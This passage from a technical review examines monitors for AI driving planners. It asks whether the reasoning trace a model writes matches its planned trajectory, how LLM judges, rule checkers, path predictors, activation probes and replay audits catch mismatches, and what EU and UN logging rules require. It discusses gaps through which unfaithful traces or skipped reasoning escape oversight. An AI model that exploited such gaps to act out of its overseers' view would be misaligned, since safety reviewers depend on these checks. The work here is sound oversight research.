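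The description rates may not carry over either, because a model that reasons only in hard scenes writes its traces where they are likely to be worst. Yu and colleagues found Alpamayo's traces least reliable for manoeuvres such as lane changes and yielding. One advantage of CF-VLA, the model that Peng and colleagues built, is that its log shows how its self-criticism changed its meta-actions, so finding this out doesn't require an experiment. Those changes don't establish whether the trajectory follows the corrected meta-actions.

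Using two separate planners adds a condition for the text to explain the car's action. In DriveVLM-Dual, the text has to match the slow model's trajectory, and the car has to follow that trajectory. If each condition holds in 80% of cases and the failures are independent, both hold in only 64%, even before accounting for the slow model's guidance going out of date.

The form of the information passed between the two planners probably matters too. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single planning token before it generates the trajectory, much as AsyncDriver passes on a single vector, and the meaning of ORION's text seems not to reach the trajectory. Alpamayo's trajectory component reads the stored keys and values of the trace, as TIC-VLA's fast planner does, and the meaning of Alpamayo's trace does reach the trajectory. These are only two designs, and they also differ in training. Where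 the slow reasoner writes text, the developer of a dual-system planner could test this by shuffling the words, passing on the resulting guidance and checking whether the fast planner's trajectory changes.

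## Monitors that compare the trace with the trajectory

Editing a trace and replanning takes several runs of the planner, so it suits a laboratory better than a moving car. On the road, a monitor gets one trace and one trajectory per planning step and can check whether they agree. This check tests only whether the trace describes the trajectory, whereas Nguyen and colleagues and the KAIST group tested whether the trace influences it.

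The most detailed test of such a monitor for driving seems to be the August 2026 work of Yu and colleagues at the University of Virginia, who monitored Alpamayo 1.5. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), this model outputs a trace and a 64-point trajectory covering the next 6.4 seconds. It writes a trace at every planning step, so the test did not include planners that skip reasoning.

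### Three steps to a verdict

The first step is to decide whether the trace is reliable enough to compare with the trajectory. Yu and colleagues call a trace reliable if the camera images support its claims about the scene, the action it proposes is safe, and that action follows from the reasons given. A trace about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead fails if the only nearby vehicle is in the next lane. A trace that proposes nudging left to overtake fails if a car is coming the other way.

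In the DriveAlignBench benchmark, 50 of the 150 traces (33.3%) were unreliable, and 43 of those 50 made claims that the images didn't support. People made these judgements without seeing the trajectory. A monitor in a car would have to make them automatically.

The second step turns the trajectory into evidence that a judge can compare with a sentence. The monitor keeps one point every 0.8 seconds and lists the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration. These positions are relative to the direction in which the car was first pointing, which is misleading on a bend. The monitor therefore also takes the possible routes from a detailed map and picks the one that minimises

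Σ eₖ²

where eₖ is the sideways distance from trajectory point k to the centre of that route's lane. The judge receives these distances too.

In the previous section's example of a left nudge on a road that bends right, the trace gave a trash bin sticking out into the lane as the reason. The judge flagged a mismatch between the trace and trajectory when it had only the raw positions, but accepted them as consistent once it also had the distances from the lane centre.

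Choosing the route that best fits the trajectory could hide some errors. For example, a car that takes the wrong branch at a fork may still stay in the centre of the wrong lane. The judge also receives the route's change of heading, so it might detect the error, but Yu and colleagues do not report testing this case.

In the third step, the judge, usually a language model, scores the match from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement). The monitor raises an alarm at a score of 1 or 2.

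### Reliable traces come mostly from routine driving

The share of reliable traces depends strongly on the manoeuvre:

| Manoeuvre in the trace | Reliable traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Holding a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Following another vehicle | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Searching for a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Changing lane | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 | 38% |
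| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Some of these groups are very small, and a trace can belong to two of them. Still, the traces are clearly better when the reason is plainly visible, such as a truck directly ahead, than when the model has to work out which lane leads where or whether a gap is free.

Adaptive-reasoning planners write traces mostly in hard scenes, so the same pattern would make their traces much less reliable on average. Suppose a car keeps its lane for 900 planning steps and changes lane for 100. At the rates above, about 77% of the traces would be reliable if the planner wrote one at every step, but only 38% would be if it wrote them only during lane changes. Testing a monitor on the first planner would therefore greatly overstate how well it works on the second.

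The pattern may not carry over neatly to adaptive planners. They often write longer traces than Alpamayo and train specifically on hard scenes, which may improve their traces. The labels in the table also describe what the trace proposes, not what the scene required. Some bad lane-change traces may come from easy scenes where the car had no reason to change lanes, and a gate might skip reasoning in those scenes.

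A first check would take little work because Yu and colleagues have released the 150 pairs. A researcher could run a gate such as the Arbiter over the scenes and compare the traces it would keep with those it would drop. A proper answer would need labelled traces from a planner that actually skips reasoning.

### How often the judge is right

Yu and colleagues tested the comparison only on the 100 reliable traces. People found that 26 of the trajectories did not carry out the manoeuvre in the trace. Three measures show how well a monitor finds these mismatches:

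- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of mismatches that raise an alarm.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a monitor needs both to score well.

The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, raised 25 alarms when it had the lane evidence, and 21 of them were correct. Its precision was 21/25, or 0.84, its recall 21/26, or 0.81, and its F1 0.82. The other judges also did better with lane evidence:

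| Judge | F1, raw positions | F1, with lane evidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The last two columns are for the version with lane evidence. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, beat Opus 5.5 when only Qwen had the lane evidence. A good map may therefore help a carmaker more than a bigger judge model.

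A monitor that uses fixed rules instead of a judge did much worse. It translates both the trace and the trajectory into meta-actions, using a 200-phrase dictionary and thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature, and checks whether they match. It found 9 of the 26 mismatches, with an F1 of 0.38.

Yu and colleagues built these rules to reconstruct the consistency check that NVIDIA used when training Alpamayo-R1. NVIDIA reports that this training improved consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. If the reconstruction is close to the original, a gain measured with NVIDIA's check may not account for many of the mismatches that a person would see. But Yu and colleagues warn that the two checks may differ.

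Even with lane evidence, the judges sometimes read traces too literally. Qwen rejected a trace about stopping because the almost stationary car was still moving at 0.02 to 0.06 metres per second. The evidence also leaves out other road users. For a trace such as "keep distance", the judge must guess from the car's own speed whether the gap is closing, and Qwen flagged a trajectory that people considered safe because the car accelerated mildly.

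The same limit would apply at the crossing. If the trace says "slow down for the van", the judge can check that the car slows down. It doesn't have the location of the van or the crossing, so it can't check whether the car slows down soon enough.

### What an alarm says about danger

Of the 100 trajectories with a reliable trace, 9 were unsafe. When given lane evidence, each of the four judges flagged 7 of these 9. Opus 5.5 had the fewest false alarms, flagging 18 of the 91 safe trajectories, while Jev flagged 38. The monitors in the comparison that ignore the trace each flagged at most 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories.

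A better judge would do little to reduce those 18 false alarms. People found 19 mismatches among the safe trajectories, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would raise 19 false alarms. Most departures from a sound trace are harmless, such as staying in the lane when the trace proposes a lane change that can wait.

On ordinary roads, false alarms would outnumber real ones by far more than on the benchmark. If one trajectory in 10,000 is unsafe and the benchmark's rates hold, roughly one alarm in 2,500 would concern an unsafe trajectory. At ten planning steps a second, the monitor would raise about two false alarms per second. The actual false-alarm rate could be much lower, because Yu and colleagues chose varied scenes and routine driving may produce fewer mismatches. But if the rate is anywhere near this high, the car can't brake at every alarm.

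Because 9 unsafe trajectories is a small sample, Yu and colleagues also ran Alpamayo 1.5 in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and collected 15 more cases with a reliable trace and an unsafe trajectory. In 10 of them the trajectory departed from the trace, and the judges flagged between 6 and 9 of these. The lane evidence did not clearly help this time. The labels are also less certain here, since a second annotator agreed on only 13 of 19 reliability judgements before the two settled on the final set.

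In the other 5 cases the trajectory matched its trace, so this kind of monitor cannot detect them. A reliable trace proposes a safe action, so if a trajectory follows one and is still unsafe, the danger must lie in how the car carries out the action. For example, a car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h has slowed down for the van, but it may still hit a pedestrian who steps out.

### Fewer alarms, or faster ones

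A developer can make the monitor stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which it raises an alarm. For Opus 5.5 with lane evidence, the choice looks like this:

| Alarm at a score of | Precision | Recall | Alarms per 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 2 or lower | 0.84 | 0.81 | 25 |
| 3 or lower | 0.60 | 0.96 | about 42 |
| 4 or lower | 0.34 | 1.00 | about 76 |

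Yu and colleagues suggest the strictest setting for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the most lenient one for a minor response, such as saving the plan for an engineer. The strictest setting misses nearly three quarters of the mismatches.

Another option is to wait for two alarms in a row, since the planner may correct itself a tenth of a second later. In a test with Qwen on 92 of the pairs, this cut false alarms from 16 to 2 but raised missed mismatches from 3 to 10. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.88, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.60, and F1 barely changed. Requiring three in a row lowered recall to 0.44 with no further gain in precision.

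This rule has another drawback for a planner that skips reasoning, because two alarms in a row require two traces in a row. If the planner reasons at one step and skips the next, even a serious mismatch cannot satisfy it.

The rule also requires a judge that can check every trajectory, and most of the judges are far too slow:

| Monitor with lane evidence | F1 | Typical time per check | Distance at 50 km/h |
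|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 3.75 s | 52 m |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 30.5 s | 424 m |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | not measured | – |

DeepSeek can check about one plan in 38, and Qwen one in 305. Qwen is slow despite its size because it generates 4,757 tokens per check, most of them hidden reasoning before its answer. Jev can make 9.8 checks a second because it returns a probability for each of the five scores instead of generating text. The monitor then takes the most likely score.

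A carmaker could run 38 copies of DeepSeek to check every plan, but each verdict would still arrive 3.75 seconds late. If the planner produces a bad plan 40 metres before the van, the alarm comes when the car is 12 metres past it. An engineer reading the log could still use that alarm, but it comes too late for braking. DeepSeek therefore covers almost no actions under the last of the five conditions for coverage, unless the planner repeats the same mistake for several seconds.

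Jev is nearly fast enough, but it raises the most false alarms of the judges. Even with its delay of a tenth of a second, the car must either wait for each verdict and react to everything a step later, or drive the first step of each trajectory unchecked. The measured times also exclude preparing the lane evidence. But Jev ran on a remote server, and running it in the car would avoid the network delay.

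### Text that a simple rule can check

The fixed rules failed partly because Alpamayo can describe a manoeuvre in any wording. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) avoids this by restricting the planner's statement to one of four speed decisions and a target, such as "stop within 16 m". A rule then classifies the next three seconds of the trajectory as one of the same four decisions. The trajectory counts as a stop if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, as slowing down or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and as keeping speed otherwise.

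Training only on recorded drives would not make the planner's trajectory follow its stated decision. Each recorded scene has only one decision and one trajectory, so the planner can learn the trajectory from the scene and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the planner several decisions for the same scene, each with its own trajectory. Without these extra examples, the share of plans that contradicted the stated decision rose from 2% to 25%.

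They also compared the stated decisions with what the car went on to do, and included two earlier planners:

| Planner | Decision differs from the plan | Decision differs from the driving that followed |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 83.5% | 69.6% |
| SimLingo | 49.3% | 21.0% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

Commit2Drive's plan nearly always matches its text, yet about half the time the car ends up doing something else, because the planner has replaced the plan in the meantime. This matters little if every step comes with a new decision. In a dual-system planner that reuses a trace for two or three seconds, the trace could match the plan when the slow reasoner writes it and be wrong about the car soon after. SimLingo's text describes the later driving better than it describes the plan, so a monitor that reads only the plan would raise many needless alarms. (Commit2Drive's figures come from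 just ten simulated routes.)

MindDrive's conflicts between text and trajectory show why an alarm shouldn't automatically make the car follow the text. Zhang and colleagues compared both with the expert driver's choices in recorded scenes and found that the text was wrong in 71% of conflicts and the trajectory in 13%. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, the text described keeping a slow or moderate speed while the planned speeds rose, and the car hit the pedestrian. A monitor would have raised an alarm there, but also on most other frames.

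The robot controller in *Do What You Say* (2025) samples several action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and uses a vision-language model to pick the sequence that best fits the written plan. This makes sense only if the plan is sound. A driving version would also need time to predict several outcomes at each step.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their rule could run in the car and catch the remaining 1.8% of mismatches, though they didn't use it that way. It could also help a dual-system planner, where a language model would translate each new trace once into a condition, such as "speed falls by more than 1 m/s within three seconds", and the rule would test every new trajectory against it. Yu and colleagues' fixed-rule monitor takes only about 2 milliseconds per check, so these checks would be fast enough. However, the rule would cover only the car's speed, and the translation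 could introduce errors.

### Checking the trace while the model writes it

As planners become more consistent, comparing the trace with the trajectory will reveal fewer mismatches, and it never detects a false trace that the car follows. Detecting such a trace requires checking it against the scene, which Yu and colleagues did by hand.

TRUST, a method from October 2026, automates a version of that step and also tries to correct the trace. A second model receives the camera images and the trace so far, and estimates whether the finished trace will be correct. It scores the possible next tokens, and the planner favours those more likely to lead to a correct trace. To train the second model, the developers had the planner write six traces per scene and kept the scenes whose traces contradicted each other. A vision-language model then labelled each trace as right, wrong or unclear.

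On Alpamayo 1.5, the second model matched those labels 88.9% of the time, and steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. Steering corrected 76% of the wrong traces and introduced errors into about 6% of the correct ones. In one scene, it changed the trace's proposed action from nudging left around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist to stopping for a real stop sign.

The labels come from a model, so some of this gain may reflect that model's biases. When a different model judged 100 of the scenes, the share of correct traces rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, and TRUST recognised 71% of the wrong ones. At that rate, TRUST would miss about 14 of the 50 unreliable traces in DriveAlignBench, which would still reach the comparison with the trajectory.

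The effect on driving is less certain. In 300 difficult scenes, steering cut collisions from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). But the developers defined a scene as difficult if the unsteered planner had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, and such scenes tend to go better on a second attempt even without steering. Across all 888 scenes, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which means they rose from 98 to 104 in the other 588. Picking the best of four complete traces didn't reduce collisions even in the difficult scenes, which is some evidence that the steering itself helped there.

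Correct text also helps only if the planner acts on it. With steering, Alpamayo generated more than twice as many statements about braking and slowed down more after them. On a robot arm, the same method corrected many statements about what the gripper was holding, but the arm completed no more tasks than before.

TRUST adds about 81% to Alpamayo's running time. If a planner needs 99 milliseconds per step, as NVIDIA reports for its road tests, steering would raise that to roughly 180 milliseconds, and a planner running at ten steps a second would miss every other step. An adaptive-reasoning planner would have this delay only in scenes where it reasons. When the planner skips reasoning, TRUST has no text to check, so it can't correct a wrong decision to skip.

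## Monitoring the actions that have no trace

If a planner skips reasoning at the parked van, a monitor can still use the planned trajectory, the sensor data and, with the developer's permission, the planner's internal activations. All three exist at every step, including those where a trace monitor can only report "unknown".

### Distance and speed rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes each rule as a condition and a proper response, such as braking. A mathematical proof shows that the car will not collide if the condition holds when the response begins. The proof treats every vehicle as a black box, so it applies whether or not the planner reasoned.

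For one car following another, the condition is that the gap exceeds

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a throughout its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b. If both cars drive at 50 km/h, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the safe gap is about 23 metres.

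A monitor can also check how a car responds to an unsafe gap. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) requires a car whose gap has become unsafe to limit its acceleration during the reaction time, then brake at a minimum rate until the gap is safe again. Checking this rule catches tailgating and late braking.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof also requires other road users to behave responsibly, which a child running into the road may not do. The distance rule needs an object to measure the distance to, so a car passing the van at 50 km/h satisfies it while nobody is in view. If a pedestrian then steps out 20 metres ahead, the car is already closer than the 35 metres the formula requires for a stationary obstacle. Braking at 8 m/s² after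 half a second would stop the car about a metre short of the pedestrian. RSS includes a principle of caution where visibility is limited, but a developer applying it has to assume how suddenly a hidden person might appear.

### Checking the planned path

A monitor can also predict where the planned trajectory leads and take over if the result looks dangerous. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three planners that write no traces. Two of them, UniAD and VAD, are the fast planners from the DriveVLM tests.

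Argus uses a separate network to turn the camera images into an overhead map. It then predicts the next three seconds, using the car's planned steering and acceleration and assuming that pedestrians keep the same direction and speed. It draws enlarged boxes around the car and everyone else to allow for errors. If the car's box overlaps another, and the predicted collision is no later than the one predicted a frame earlier, Argus records a hazard. It also checks for missed stop signals and for stalling in traffic.

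With the best settings, a simple fallback controller takes over when four of the last five checks warn of a collision. It steers around obstacles and adjusts speed to whatever is ahead. The planner regains control after 20 clear checks in a row.

On 220 short simulated routes, Argus more than doubled the share that each planner completed without a violation:

| Planner | Alone | With Argus | With Argus and a perfect map |
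|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

In one scene, which closely resembles the crossing, a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle at night, and UniAD hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h. With Argus, the car stops in time. Argus needed no trace, but it could respond only once the pedestrian was visible.

At 50 km/h the car would have much less time. Argus takes about 0.37 seconds per check, nearly all of it to build the overhead map. If the checks run one after another, the fourth warning arrives about 1.5 seconds after the first image of the pedestrian, when the car has travelled 20 metres. With a ready-made map, a check takes 4 milliseconds, so faster perception would remove most of this delay.

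Argus took over before 94% of violations but didn't always prevent them. Wang and colleagues report that it prevented 64.38% of violations, a figure that averages the reductions across three types of violation and two benchmarks. Collisions per kilometre fell by 51% on the short routes and 66% on longer ones, where no planner completed any route without a violation. More than a third of the takeovers were unnecessary. That share would probably be higher on ordinary roads, because the benchmarks are full of hazards.

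The fallback controller would also need new settings for a real car. Its speed formula sets the comfortable braking rate at 20 m/s², about twice what a car can normally achieve on a dry road.

### Scene rules and unusual images

Some rules describe how objects are arranged. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) represents the current traffic scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and their spatial relations as links. A developer writes each rule as a more general graph, and the monitor returns "true" if the scene satisfies it and "false" otherwise.

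Such a rule could recognise a parked vehicle next to a crossing and trigger a lower speed limit before anyone appears. That would help in the van example, but only if a developer had anticipated this arrangement and the perception system had detected both the van and the crossing. The method also needs a better way of comparing graphs before it is suitable for use while driving.

SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), uses only camera images. Its autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trains on the same images as the driving model. *MarMot* (2023) explains that a new image the autoencoder rebuilds badly may differ from the training data, and the driving model may be unreliable on it.

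SelfOracle could therefore raise an alarm in heavy snow, but not at an ordinary parked van. In its own tests, signs of trouble appeared up to six seconds before the driving model failed, but the images grew steadily stranger along the test tracks, which gave more warning than a pedestrian stepping into the road would. SelfOracle also doesn't check whether the trajectory is sensible, and it was among the monitors that missed most of the unsafe trajectories in Yu and colleagues' test.

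### Reading the planner's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. To build one, a developer records the activations h at many planning steps and labels each step, for instance by whether a pedestrian is near the car's path. Training then finds weights w and an offset c so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

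is high when the label applies and low when it doesn't. Running such a probe takes very little computation. If it is well calibrated, a pedestrian is near the path in about 20% of the steps where p is 0.2, which helps the developer choose a threshold for alarms.

When a step has no trace, a probe might show that the planner has detected a pedestrian even though it plans to hold its speed. AsyncDriver already uses small networks that work much like such a probe during training, and switches them off afterwards.

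Work on failure detection for VLAs has grown in 2026, mostly for robots. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses probes to predict failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a robot monitor that needs no examples of failure and combines two signals. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the last layer's activations from those in the training data:

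D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the training activations, and Σ describes how they vary. A deviation counts more in a direction where the training activations vary little.

The second signal is disagreement between successive plans about the moments they both cover. Successive driving trajectories also overlap in this way. A planner that alternates between stopping and driving on would raise an alarm, but one that plans to hold 50 km/h at every step would not, even if that speed is unsafe. Sudden braking for a pedestrian also looks like disagreement, even though it is correct.

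Nobody seems to have published a test of such a probe on a driving planner. Researchers could start with AdaThinkDrive or AutoVLA, but they would need labels from scenes where the model skips reasoning, because its activations may differ there. Even a good probe can't find a hazard that the model failed to perceive. And if the activations encode the pedestrian, the planner may still not have used that information to choose the trajectory.

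### What a trace adds

If a pedestrian is visible in the car's path, a trace monitor adds little to a path check, which can detect the conflict faster and without text. The trace is more useful when the geometry shows no danger yet, as with the van before anyone steps out. It can also reveal a misread signal, such as "the officer is waving us through" when the officer is signalling the car to stop. A path check may register the officer only as a person standing beside the lane.

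Each kind of monitor can catch dangerous steps the other misses, but the benefit shrinks if both tend to miss the same ones. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous steps, 30 have no trace and a trace monitor catches 56 of the other 70. If a path check catches 60% of the remaining 44, the two monitors together catch about 82. But the gate may have skipped some of the 30 because the hazard was barely visible in the camera images, and a path check that uses the same cameras could miss it too. If the path check catches only 30% of the steps without a trace, the total falls to about 73. A monitor with its own lidar or radar would probably do better, although neither sensor can reliably detect a child completely hidden behind a van.

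### Running a skipped step again

If a model can answer both with and without reasoning, a developer can load the saved input from a step where the model skipped reasoning and run it again with reasoning turned on. The model then writes a trace for a scene that had none.

This trace comes from a different computation. In the car, the model produced a trajectory directly from the scene, but in the replay it first generates a trace, which becomes part of the input for a new trajectory. The trace did not exist when the car acted, so it can't have influenced the action and fails the third condition for coverage, even if it describes the action perfectly.

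It can still show whether the gate was right to skip reasoning. The developer should first replay the step without reasoning to confirm that the saved input reproduces the original trajectory. After that, several runs with reasoning are better than one, because a model may write a different trace each time. The results suggest different problems:

| New trace | New trajectory | Likely explanation |
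|---|---|---|
| Mentions a real hazard | Safer | The gate overlooked a scene where reasoning helps |
| Mentions a real hazard | Unchanged | The model can describe the hazard but doesn't respond to it |
| Omits a real hazard | Unchanged | The model probably didn't perceive the hazard |
| Mentions a hazard that isn't there | More cautious | Reasoning introduced an error, and skipping it was better |

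Someone has to establish independently which hazards were real. Later frames of the recording can help, since they may show, for example, a child stepping out. Even if nobody steps out, the hidden pavement was still a risk, so the reviewer has to judge the decision by what the cameras could show at the time.

The replay results also depend on how the model was trained. CF-VLA has learned to identify problems in its plan whenever it reasons, so its replays would overstate the number of overlooked hazards. AdaThinkDrive learned answers with and without reasoning for every training scene, so it should give a less biased count. For a dual-system planner, the developer would instead run the slow reasoner on the skipped observation. This shows what guidance the fast planner would have received, but not whether it would have used it.

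### Random audits

Replaying every skipped step would take a lot of computation, so a developer might pick steps at random. Suppose each skipped step has a 1% chance of selection, independently of the others, and a hazard lasts 20 steps. The chance of selecting at least one of those steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. The table shows the effect of larger samples for an hour of driving at ten steps a second, with reasoning skipped at 90% of steps:

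| Share of skipped steps replayed | Replays per hour | Chance of sampling the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 324 | 18% |
| 5% | 1,620 | 64% |
| 10% | 3,240 | 88% |
| 14% | 4,536 | 95% |

Replay time depends on the model. AdaThinkDrive takes 0.86 seconds per answer with reasoning, so 324 replays take less than five minutes. AutoVLA takes 10.5 seconds per answer, so the same number of replays takes 57 minutes, nearly as long as the drive.

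The chance of catching the hazard also depends on how the developer spreads the sample. Replaying every hundredth step takes as much compute as replaying a 1% random sample and gives a 20% chance. Replaying blocks of 20 consecutive steps, again 1% of the total, lowers the chance to about 2%, because most of the replays fall in the same few scenes.

An audit can sample a hazard and still miss it, because the new trace may omit it. If the model's traces omit the same 30% of hazards every time, a 1% audit finds about 13% of the hazards that last 20 steps, instead of 18%.

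Audits are more useful for estimating how often the gate goes wrong. If a fraction p of skipped steps are faulty, the chance that n random audits find no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 300 audits without a fault, the fault rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. If each audit detects only 70% of faults, these bounds rise to about 1.4% and 0.14%.

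Even 0.1% is a weak guarantee for a car. In the hour of driving above, it would allow 32 faulty steps, or between one and two missed hazards of 20 steps each. To show with the same confidence that the gate misses less than one such hazard in 1,000 hours, the developer would need nearly five million fault-free audits.

Audits are more efficient when combined with other monitors. A developer could replay 20% of skipped steps where an independent detector finds a pedestrian near the road, and 0.5% elsewhere. The audit would then have a 99% chance of replaying at least one step of a 20-step hazard with a visible pedestrian. To correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall fault rate, the developer would count each fault from the first group as 5 steps and each from the second as 200. The second group still needs to be sampled because the detector would find nobody near the van.

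### What the car has to log

A monitor can't calculate its own coverage from a folder of traces. For every planning step, the log needs:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The gate's choice | Whether the planner reasoned, reused guidance, ignored it or skipped reasoning |
| Time of the observation behind the trace | How old the trace was |
| Whether the planner used the guidance, and with what weight | Whether the trace could have influenced the action |
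| Which plan the car executed | Whether the action came from the planner or a fallback controller |
| When the monitor finished its check | Whether an alarm could have changed the action |

Without the fourth record, a monitor could attribute braking by a fallback controller like the one in Argus to the planner, and wrongly flag a mismatch between the planner's action and its trace.

At 20 bytes per step and ten steps a second, these records take up less than a megabyte per hour of driving. Replays take up far more space because they require the camera images, along with the car's recent motion, the navigation instruction and the software version. A developer could save these inputs only for the randomly selected steps.

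### What recording rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies directly in every EU member state, lists 17 kinds of event that fully automated vehicles must record. They include activation, emergency operation, a detected collision, a system failure and an aborted lane change. For each event, the vehicle stores the date, time, position and software version, and the reason "as appropriate".

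None of the 17 events is a gate decision, and the rules don't require a record of the age of a trace, the use of guidance or the plan the car executed. A carmaker could put a trace in the "reason" field, but the regulation doesn't require one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking in March 2026 but left the recording list unchanged.

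The format isn't suited to these records either. The regulation recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps, enough for about six months of events. A planner that logs every step at ten steps a second would fill that storage in just over four minutes. The timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, or ten planning steps, which is too coarse to measure the age of a trace.

The regulation's test scenarios include hidden pedestrians. If the car can't avoid hitting one, it must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. This requirement applies to the car's braking, regardless of whether the planner reasoned.

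A UN forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, is still pending and will take effect unless more than a fifth of countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a companion text whose draft required no specific technology, so a planner that never writes a trace could presumably comply.

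The UN approach to data storage is also based on events. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises guidance from April 2026 under which cars record time-stamped events, such as activation and fallback responses. They also record continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around triggers such as collisions. The summary doesn't mention reasoning text or gate decisions, so the UN rules probably don't require cars to record them.

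A correction listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. After a collision at the crossing, an investigator could replay those images through the planner with reasoning turned on, if the car had also saved the planner's other inputs.

In the United States, the standards organisation SAE has published a recommended practice, *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), with a minimum set of data for reconstructing a crash. It too covers only events that pass a trigger threshold.

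If the car passes the van at 50 km/h and nobody steps out, none of these triggers is likely to fire, so the gate's decision goes unrecorded. The UN working group has begun to discuss recording near misses, but in March 2026 it was still clarifying what should count as one.
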